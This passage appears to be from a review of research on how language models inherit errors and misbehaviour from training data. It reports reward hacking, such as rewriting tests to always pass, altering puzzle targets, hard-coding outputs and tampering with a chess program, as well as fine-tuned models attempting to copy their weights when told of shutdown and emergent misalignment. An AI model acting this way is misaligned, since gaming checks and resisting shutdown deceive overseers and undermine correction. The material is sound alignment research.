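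This left open whether the models were repeating bugs from their training data. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) searched for the buggy and fixed versions of the same lines in Stack-v2, a public collection of code used to train several open models. The models wrote the bug more often than the fix whichever versions the collection contained, even when it contained neither. They favored the bug most when the collection contained only the bug. When it contained only the fix, the models were barely more likely to write the fix.

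Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the probabilities that the models gave to the buggy and fixed versions, and which version scored higher depended on the measure. The table shows how often the fix scored higher in one model, StarCoder2-7B, on each of two measures: the lowest probability of any token in the line, and the geometric mean of the probabilities of all its tokens.

| Versions in the training data | Share of pairs | Lowest probability favours the fix | Geometric mean favours the fix |
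|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 76% | 57% |
| Both | 13% | 73% | 51% |
| Only the fix | 14% | 68% | 62% |
| Only the bug | 7% | 78% | 44% |

Al-Kaswan and colleagues take the lowest token probability as a sign that the models have learned something about correctness, and that the bug appears when the model generates text. But the probability of a whole line is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the lowest one does not determine what a model writes. Suppose the bug's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the fix's have 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The fix has the higher minimum, but the model writes the bug 16% of the time and the fix 7.5%. Fixes were also longer on average, which lowers their probability further. So the models may have assigned the bug a higher probability overall.

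The high rate of bugs also partly reflects how the dataset was built. It contains only places where a programmer wrote the bug and it was plausible enough to get past testing and review. In these places, a wrong line came naturally to at least one programmer. We can therefore infer little from the two-to-one ratio about how often a model's code is buggy in general. The ratio does show that a model trained on human code is prone to the same slips as people, whether or not it has seen them before.

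### Shared misconceptions

People also write down false beliefs. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the training objective encourages it, as it does when the answer is common in human text. In their tests, the largest models were generally the least truthful. One explanation is that models that predict text better also predict people's mistakes better.

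That finding is now mainly of historical interest. Many of the questions were included because GPT-3, the largest model tested, had answered them wrongly. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the version trained only to predict text did slightly better on the test than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, so truthfulness did not keep falling as models improved. The pull towards common errors was real, but a much larger gain came from further training on human feedback, which has an objective other than imitation.

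### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

If imitation reproduced every error faithfully, a model could never do better than the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this and then show how models get around it. Suppose $k$ experts $f_1,\dots,f_k$ each label an equal random share of the data. The model with the lowest cross-entropy is their average, $\bar f$, and its expected reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

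$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

A model that matches the data exactly can't beat the best expert unless it samples at a low temperature, which makes likely outputs even more likely. At a temperature near zero, the model always gives the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

If chess players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six worse ones, at 10% each, a model that matches them also plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the model plays the best move every time. If the players' errors instead all fall on one tempting move, they play that move 60% of the time, so the low-temperature model always plays it and does worse than any of the players it imitates.

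Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games from an online server, leaving out players above a certain rating. The training data contained only the moves and the result of each game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diversity in its data. Most of the gain at low temperature came from a small share of positions, where a single blunder can decide the game.

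*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the condition on errors with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each of the 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but at the ordinary temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

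But Abreu and colleagues also note that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a majority vote may repeat them. A model can still be more accurate than its sources if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, and each writes 80% of the text in their own field, with the other writing the rest. A model that gives answers in the same proportions as the text is right 82% of the time ($0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5$), compared with 70% for either person across both fields. This works without low-temperature sampling because the expert in each field already writes most of its text.

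For two experts $a$ and $b$, write $r_a(x)$ for expert $a$'s reward on question $x$ and $g_a(x)$ for the share of the text on $x$ that $a$ wrote. Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\bigr]>0.$$

On the whole, each expert must write more on the questions they answer better. In the example, this quantity is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$, and the model's gain is half of it, or 12 percentage points. A model can also combine facts that no single person knew together, if it learns how they connect.

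### When reproducing errors is specification gaming

Copying mistakes meets the full test more reliably than causal confusion does, provided the developer wanted correct output. A model that reproduces a programmer's bugs has a lower loss than one that silently fixes them, even though its code is wrong. This is true on the training distribution itself and with unlimited data. The health model that predicted cost had the same problem, because its labels accurately recorded something other than what the hospital needed.

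The definition of specification gaming covers a model that does exactly what it was trained to do, though "gaming" may seem an odd word for this. The model's predictions would be a success if the developer only wanted to know what programmers are likely to type next.

The chess models are consistent with this. Low-temperature sampling improves on the demonstrators by departing, after training, from the distribution the models were trained to match. It removes errors that vary between demonstrators but leaves the ones they share. To remove shared errors, a developer has to change the labels, for example by filtering out known bugs, or add training that rewards correct answers.

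## Supervised training on examples of gaming

Demonstrations can contain gaming as well as ordinary errors. Developers often fine-tune a language model on answers written by a stronger one, and if the stronger model cheated on the tests in some of those answers, the training data includes its cheating. A model can learn to game tests from such examples without reinforcement learning. In the experiment closest to ordinary practice, however, fine-tuning alone produced little cheating, and most of the cheating appeared when reinforcement learning followed the fine-tuning.

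### A puzzle with an editable test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, based that experiment on an arithmetic game. The player must reach a target number by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the given numbers, using each exactly once.

The model receives two Python files. One, `solution.py`, contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer. The other, `test.py`, contains a function that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can change the puzzle or the test as well as fill in the blank. Khalifa and colleagues define two rewards:

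- $R_{\text{proxy}}=1$ if the returned test passes, and 0 otherwise.
- $R_{\text{true}}=1$ if the answer solves the original puzzle, and 0 otherwise.

A hack is a response with $R_{\text{proxy}}=1$ and $R_{\text{true}}=0$. Arithmetic is easy to check, so hacks could be counted exactly, which is rarely possible in real software projects. One puzzle gave the numbers 6, 10, 83 and 96 and the target 57. After several failed attempts, one model changed the target to 175, which is $96+83+6-10$. Another model replaced the test with a function that always returns "True".

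To prepare models for this task, they first collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They kept the 15,599 that passed the proxy, which is a common way to clean such data. About 187 of these (1.2%) were hacks, which o4-mini occasionally produced without being told to when it couldn't solve a puzzle.

The filter made the data worse in one respect. It kept only examples that passed the test, which removed those where o4-mini failed to solve a puzzle and submitted a wrong answer, but not those where it failed and then cheated. So in the remaining data, every failure to solve a puzzle ended in cheating. A model that imitated this data perfectly would cheat whenever it got stuck, even though cheating was rare overall.

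### From near zero to 96%

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding them for passing the proxy and for correct formatting. Two of the eight, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles.

They then fine-tuned those six on the 15,599 examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models hardly ever hacked immediately after fine-tuning, but hacking appeared within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it reached 80–90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely next word and 85.0% when it sampled normally. It solved fewer puzzles honestly as it hacked more.

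Hacking rates stayed low in some models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, even after reinforcement learning, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may be responsible, but they did not test this.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, repeated the supervised stage on Qwen3-8B with the same code and data and found more hacking. After fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning, the model hacked 4.7% of the time. In 2.0% of responses it replaced the test with one that always passed, in 1.6% it removed the rule about using each number once, and in 0.8% it substituted an easier puzzle. They don't report how often Qwen3-8B hacked before fine-tuning, so some of this hacking may predate it.

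That rate is about four times the share of hacks in the training examples. This may be because a weaker model gets stuck more often than its teacher did, and it learned from the examples to cheat when stuck.

Even a low rate matters to reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a hack only if the model produces one. In Khalifa and colleagues' runs, the model wrote eight answers to each puzzle. If it hacks once in 10,000 answers, a set of eight contains a hack 0.08% of the time. At a rate of 4.7%, the chance is

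$$1-(1-0.047)^8=32\%.$$

### How much contamination matters

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same data without the hacks, then ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, which is the best evidence that the cheating examples caused the later hacking. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

In a further experiment, they kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and replaced honest solutions with hacks until hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20% of it. The table shows roughly where hacking levelled off during later reinforcement learning.

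| Model | 5% hacks | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

Hacking also began earlier when the data contained more hacks. The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% with about 187 hacks among 15,599 training examples, but reached about 80% with 100 among 2,000. The comparison is not exact, because the larger dataset also gave the model far more practice at solving puzzles.

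The result for Qwen2.5-3B is harder to interpret. This model hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, so it did not need examples to learn to hack. Fine-tuning on data that were 95% honest may even have reduced its hacking. The experiment did not include a dataset with no hacks, which would have settled the question.

Removing every hack requires a reliable way to recognise one, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for longer programming tasks. Ward and colleagues tested imperfect filtering on Terminal Wrench, a public collection of recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on a computer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, on a mixture in which half the recordings showed hacks. They then tested the model, with no reinforcement learning in between, on 99 new tasks whose grading programs had exploitable flaws.

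They compared training on the full dataset, on one without any hacks, and on one from which an imperfect detector had removed a fifth of the hacks. The detector removes 10 of the 50 hacks in every 100 recordings, which only lowers their share of the data from 50% to 44%. To lower it to 1.2%, the share in the Countdown data, a filter would have to catch almost 99% of the hacks.

Only the models trained on unfiltered and partly filtered data hacked on more than roughly 5% of the new tasks, while the untrained model and the one trained on fully filtered data stayed below that. This is direct evidence that supervised training on hacks can produce hacking on new tasks, but not strong evidence about how much, because Ward and colleagues trained one model per method and ran each task only once for the two models that hacked most.

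With complete filtering, the model still hacked on about 30% of tasks when the prompt told it to look for exploits, the same rate as before training.

Ward and colleagues' own method adds two sets of neurons to the model, lets the examples that a detector flags change only one set, and deletes that set after training. Their detector flagged a fifth of the hacks, yet the resulting model never hacked, even when told to. It also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on fully filtered data. They point out that refusing to hack when a user asks is not always desirable.

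### Harmless demonstrations

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) studied how far gaming spreads when the training examples cover many tasks, rather than one as in *Countdown-Code*. Its dataset contains 1,073 short conversations across 35 kinds of low-stakes task. In each one, the user asks for something and says how they will grade it, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well. For example, the user might ask for a readable summary and say they will grade it on sentence length, or ask for a function and say they will run a few particular tests.

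GPT-4o wrote the examples, and a separate GPT-4o judge removed any that contained lies or harmful advice. Taylor and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models on the rest, without using reinforcement learning.

After this training, the models exploited grading methods that had not appeared in the examples. Given a choice of graders, they preferred one likely to overlook poor work, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave the maximum score. In all but two of the evaluations, they hacked more than both the original models and models trained on a control dataset without hacks.

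The test least like the training examples was a chess game played through a command line. The model could win by finding a flaw in the chess program and tampering with the game. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 tried this 94% of the time, even when nobody suggested it.

Fine-tuning made the model more inclined to hack but less able to do it. When the prompt explicitly told the models to hack, the success rate fell from 27% before fine-tuning to 8% after. The control model did about as badly, so the likely cause is training on single replies, which gives no practice at multi-step tasks.

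GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to grading. It sometimes described plans for a dictatorship, and when told it would be shut down, it was more likely to try to copy its own weights. Such misbehavior was generally less frequent than after training on insecure code or harmful medical advice, which other researchers had found to cause broad misconduct. Training on the full variety of tasks had this effect even when Taylor and colleagues diluted the hacks heavily with ordinary conversations, but training on the coding examples alone did not.

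The examples are artificial in an important way because the user announces the grading method. The model may therefore learn to treat an announced grading method as the real request. This would explain the poor summaries, but it explains tampering with a chess program less naturally. Taylor and colleagues also caution that their tasks are simpler than the ones models hack in practice.

### Trick or disposition

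The evidence suggests that fine-tuned models fall somewhere between having learned a trick, which means repeating a particular exploit where it fits, and having a disposition to game tests, which means looking for whatever exploit a new test allows.

In the Countdown puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overrode the test after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without examples, never touched the test and always changed the target. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular method of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat, but the two models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

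The same training nonetheless led to different exploits on programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave their models problems from HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, and showed them up to three of the test cases for each. Among answers that passed the visible cases, the share that involved cheating rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages of training, and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen3-8B cheated in only 3% of such answers after fine-tuning and in 17% after reinforcement learning. The models mostly cheated by hard-coding the expected outputs, which is not possible in the Countdown puzzles. Another language model judged which answers involved cheating, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

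Other supervised experiments found transfer too. According to *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training GPT-4.1 on minor hacks raised its rate of more serious ones from 23% to 50%. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested models only on types of exploit that were missing from their fine-tuning data. One type was replacing the real functionality with a mock, and two of the models showed some ability to find this exploit after fine-tuning but none before.

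But the transfer can be fragile. Ward and colleagues took a model that had learned to hack Countdown puzzles and gave it programming problems in a similar two-file format. It hacked 40% of them, compared with 12% before reinforcement learning. On four of five prompts that looked less like the training task, its hacking rate was within two percentage points of its rate before reinforcement learning.

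For comparison, Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* used no supervised examples of hacking. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, with reinforcement learning on many kinds of hackable programming task. Both models learned to hack, including on some unfamiliar tasks such as those from *School of Reward Hacks*. But on a new task they often stopped after trying the first exploit they generated. Yudelson and Ivanov describe the result as a toolkit of strategies rather than a general drive for reward.

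Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned to hack but showed essentially no broader misconduct, although both developed it after supervised training on insecure code. So learning to hack does not always lead to the misconduct that Taylor and colleagues saw. That misconduct may depend on training that presents hacking as a single recognisable trait, as a curated set of examples does. A varied set of programming tasks may not present it that way. Yudelson and Ivanov offer this as only one of several possible explanations, another being that their models had too little training.

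### Documents that only describe hacking

A model can pick up some of this behaviour without seeing examples of it. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues had a language model write two large sets of documents about Claude, the AI made by Anthropic. One set described a fictional Claude that always hacks its reward when it can, and the other described a Claude that never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. The researchers then continued the text-prediction training of several base models on one set or the other.

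| Model | Before | After "always hacks" | After "never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The figures are rates of hacking on tasks that encourage a model to exaggerate or pad its answers. The criteria were loose enough to count some honest answers as hacking, so changes in the rates are more informative than the rates themselves. One of the other models showed no increase after the first set, and another showed no decrease after the second.

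Serious hacks remained very rare. After brief further training that rewarded only the format of its answers, the "always hacks" Haiku model tried to overwrite a programming test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither set. More realistic further training reduced the rate to about zero, but some milder effects remained, such as a greater tendency to agree with users' politics.

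The documents could still affect later learning after their visible effects had faded. Hu and colleagues took models that showed little sign of seeking reward after supervised training as assistants, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded hacks as well as proper solutions. All the models hacked more, but those trained on the "always hacks" documents reasoned about their reward much more often than the others. The whole study is preliminary, and it used far more text about hacking than a model would ordinarily be trained on, all of it at the end of training.

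Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a related effect when they trained a model on documents that presented hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped the documents would stop a model that later learned to hack from misbehaving more broadly. Instead, the model learned to hack sooner, after 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run, and became more broadly misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. The documents also explained how the hacks work, which may be partly why the model learned them sooner.

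### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

Filtering out every hack may not be enough if the examples include the model's reasoning. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the listed test cases was wrong. A correct program would fail that case, so the only way to pass everything was to write a special exception for it. They used these steps:

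1. They generated solutions with an instruction that encouraged the model to make such exceptions. It did so 28% of the time.
2. They kept only solutions without exceptions and checked them by hand, which left 146.
3. They fine-tuned the model on those solutions, with the instruction removed from the prompt.

The model fine-tuned without the instruction in the prompt hacked more than before on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell when the instruction stayed in the prompt during fine-tuning, as one would expect after training on honest answers.

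The reasoning before the answer seems to explain this. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. The training loss covers this reasoning as well as the final program, so training with the instruction removed taught the model to think about the tests without being asked.

Training on examples that end honestly can still increase hacking, as an invented case shows. Suppose a model considers making an exception in 10% of problems and goes through with it in half of those, so it hacks 5% of the time. Training raises the rate of considering exceptions to 50%, because the reasoning passages discuss tests so often, and lowers the rate of going through with them to 20%, because every example ends honestly. The model now hacks $0.5\times0.2=10\%$ of the time. If it had considered exceptions in 80% of problems before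 training, and training had led to the same two rates, its hacking would have fallen from 40% to 10%.

Results from other models fit this pattern. The same 146 examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before the training. In every case, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

A commenter on the post pointed out an important gap in the study, which is that nobody fine-tuned a model on the final programs alone. If the reasoning is responsible, most of the increase should disappear in that test. Some of the increase could also come from subtler traces of the instruction in text that GPT-4o-mini wrote, since the effect was strongest when the same model was then trained on that text. Azarbal and colleagues don't believe this exact procedure explains hacking in leading models.

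In Ward and colleagues' supervised experiment, agents also produced the recorded hacks under instructions to find exploits, and the training data left those instructions out. A developer who reuses a model's output should therefore check both the prompt that produced it and whether it is correct.

### Whether this is only successful imitation

One could object that copying cheating from training examples is not specification gaming, because the loss trains the model to reproduce those examples.

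The objection is correct about the training in *School of Reward Hacks*. Taylor and colleagues wanted a model that hacks, and minimizing the loss produced one, so the model did not game the loss.

*Countdown-Code* differs because its data resemble what a developer would collect if they wanted solved puzzles and relied on the test to pick good examples. Copying the hacks left in the data lowers the loss but misses that goal, and the behaviour disappeared when Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks. This meets the three-part test for specification gaming in the same way as a code model that copies programmers' bugs.

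Even here, the model does not game its training loss by editing the test. Fine-tuning compares the model's words with the teacher's and never runs the test on the model's answers. If the teacher solved the puzzle honestly, putting probability on a rewritten test only raises the loss. The behaviour learned in fine-tuning games a different objective, which applies later, when someone runs the returned files and counts a pass as success.

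Imitation also can't explain all of the results, because Taylor and colleagues' examples contained no chess and Azarbal and colleagues' contained no hacks. The loss did not train the models to hack in either situation, so their behaviour there depended on how they generalised. These cases are therefore closer to goal misgeneralisation, even though the behaviour itself games a test.

In all of these experiments, the exploit or the idea for it came from outside the model being trained. In *Countdown-Code*, the students learned to override the test by training on outputs from o4-mini, which had found this exploit without being told about it. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so trial and error may have taught o4-mini to look for such exploits before supervised training passed them on to the students.

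## Goal-like behaviour learned from pretraining text

Language models can also learn goal-like behaviour from ordinary text, without any examples of cheating. Stories, letters and news reports often describe people who want things and act to get them, and some describe machines that do the same. A model that predicts such text well has to infer the characters' goals, because those goals affect what the characters do next.

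Suppose every story in a dataset has a hero who finds a wallet. Half the heroes are greedy and keep it 90% of the time, and half are generous and keep it 10% of the time. A model that ignores the hero's character can at best give "keeps it" a 50% chance, for an average loss of 0.69, while one that infers the character from earlier pages can lower the loss to 0.33. Training therefore favours a model that represents what the hero wants. When that model writes its own story, its greedy heroes usually keep the wallet.

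People draw three different conclusions from this:

- The model depicts a character with goals when the text is about one.
- The model depicts such a character by default when someone addresses it as an AI.
- The model has goals of its own about its predictions, such as making the text easier to predict.

The wallet example supports only the claim about depiction. A model's default behaviour when addressed as an AI depends on its training text, so it has to be tested experimentally. A goal about predictions would need some other origin, since training on fixed text penalises a model that uses its predictions to steer outcomes.

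### What the training text says about AI

A model that has read many stories about treacherous AIs may predict treachery when a prompt says that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting on goals that the developers did not intend. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The four main models differed in what they read about AI:

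- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text.
- **Filtered:** the same text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main dataset, and other documents from the dataset took the place of what it removed.
- **Extra misaligned text:** unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs take a harmful option.
- **Extra aligned text:** unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs take the safe option, often after considering the harmful one.

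Tice and colleagues then told the models that they were AIs and asked them 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Articles and podcasts about AI safety were the source of 2,671 questions, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

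The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer. It includes two more models whose training included the extra misaligned text only near the end. The last column gives the rates after further training as a chatbot, with "You are an AI assistant" in the prompt.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% |
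| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Extra misaligned text throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra misaligned text in the last 9% of training | 67% | 60% | 47% |
| Extra misaligned text in the last 1% of training | 74% | 68% | 48% |
| Extra aligned text throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |

Extra aligned text had the largest effect among the four main models, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Those questions cover much the same risks as the articles, so this shows transfer to new scenarios more than to new kinds of behaviour. Stories about kind AI companions had a much smaller effect. Filtering also helped, but the filter removed a lot of technical writing along with the stories of dangerous machines, so we can't tell which removal helped.

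The further training consisted of 2.15 million example conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. After it, the model that had read misaligned text throughout chose the misaligned answer less often than the unfiltered model (27% of the time against 41%), which is the opposite of what we would expect if reading such text simply made models more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But they did not test this explanation, and the models that read such text late in training ended up worse than the unfiltered one. They also trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

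The benefit that Tice and colleagues found from aligned text persisted after training on a further 1.86 million unrelated conversations about coding and multiple-choice questions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found a much less durable effect. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a few thousand documents linking AI with compassion for animals scored 77% on the paper's test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as much text, which may explain the difference in durability.

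### What two-option questions can show

Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that guesses or always picks the first option would choose the misaligned answer about half the time. The unfiltered model's rate of 45% could therefore result from guessing on 90% of the questions and choosing the aligned answer on the rest. The rise from 45% to 51% with extra misaligned text may only mean that the model had a weaker preference for the aligned answer. The models trained on such text late are better evidence of a preference for misaligned answers, since their rates of 67% and 74% are well above what guessing would produce.

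The two-option format also presents the harmful option to the model. Suppose that a model writing freely about the successor has the AI make it secretly disloyal in 1% of continuations, make it loyal in 2%, and do something else in 97%. If the model chose between the disloyal and loyal options in the same 1:2 ratio, it would choose disloyalty 33% of the time. A high rate on such questions therefore doesn't show that a model would generate the idea unprompted, let alone carry it out over many steps. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured tendencies, not the ability to act on them.

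The questions measure what the model predicts the AI in the prompt would do. When Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2, it chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time if the prompt described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99% of the time if the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The model was the same both times, so the difference came from the character it was asked to represent. Similarly, the rates for the smaller models reflect the character they depict by default and are not evidence about goals concerning prediction.

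### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning can change that default character in ways the developer did not intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and does not mention the flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including talk of killing people and taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

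The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original 20% came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in controls where the training examples contained secure code or insecure code framed as educational. This suggests that exposure to code alone did not cause the effect.

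The usual explanation is that the model adopts a character who would write such code. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that the assistant is well-meaning and 1% sure that it is malicious. A malicious assistant always leaves a flaw in the code, and a well-meaning one does so by accident 10% of the time. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so after three of them the chance of malice is

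$$\frac{0.01\times10^3}{0.01\times10^3+0.99}=91\%.$$

If the user had asked for insecure code to teach a class, both kinds of assistant would have supplied it. The examples would then give no evidence about the assistant's character, so the chance of malice would stay at 1%. This matches the control result, although gradient descent does not literally perform this calculation.

### Evidence for and against an adopted character

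In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters inside four open models. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. The fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" AI characters, and weakened those for refusal and the assistant's identity.

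They then changed single features directly. In a model with 27 billion parameters, strengthening the feature for a harmful AI character produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, without any harmful fine-tuning. In a misaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant cut the rate of misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%. Only a minority of the features they selected had such an effect, but almost none of the randomly chosen ones did.

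The features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated them. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. Fine-tuning on these documents made the models incoherent but hardly misaligned. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents produced misaligned answers up to 10% of the time. In the model that reached 10%, pairs based on random documents produced misaligned answers about 4% of the time.

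Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role. A web page about a villain doesn't do this, because nothing in it identifies the villain with the assistant. This interpretation would also help explain why the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* worked, since they were explicitly about AIs. But the experiment could not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of using model-written text.

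Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the idea of a general evil character in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test prompt was from the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, the model behaved worse on prompts closer to those examples, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the examples from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping their content the same cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

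For comparison, they prompted the original models to act evil. If fine-tuning only switched on an evil character, the prompted and fine-tuned models should show similar correlations, but the average for the prompted models was only −0.08. The four models differed widely, though. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the prompted and fine-tuned versions had nearly the same correlation (−0.66 and −0.65), while in another model the prompted version's correlation was strongly positive.

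Their results are compatible with a character that appears more often in contexts resembling the fine-tuning data, which is also what minimizing the training loss would produce. They rule out a character that takes over equally in every context.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a trained habit will spread. They fine-tuned 120 models, each to show one of four habits under a particular system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The habits included mentioning goblins and praising the user before solving a problem. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. Habits learned under prompts whose internal representation was further from the model's default tended to spread less (a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other).

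An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the idea that a model has a default character, which influences its behaviour in many contexts and which fine-tuning can change by accident. They first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt. Then, under the playful prompt, they trained it to praise users who had proposed correct solutions, and tested how often it would confirm wrong ones. It did so 6 percentage points more often under the playful prompt than elsewhere, compared with 26 points when they skipped the first step.

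### How reliable the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and had the models continue 240 unfinished sentences. Given a sentence about being betrayed, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and about threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. The two models that showed it in both runs were among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion parameters.

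But smaller models can also become misaligned, as Vetter and colleagues' results with harmful advice show. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen datasets and found no clear relationship between size and misalignment, although it did not repeat the training runs to check for chance variation. Small details of the data also affect the results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, but that most of the apparent improvement was due to the length of the answers.

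The timing fits poorly with the simple account in which a model first infers a malicious character and then writes insecure code because of it. If that were right, the model's other answers should have changed at the start of training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill after 8 of 40 training steps, or about 1,000 examples, with no detectable change in its other answers until later. Stopping training early avoided the misconduct in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill, so the models evidently did not need a malicious character to write insecure code.

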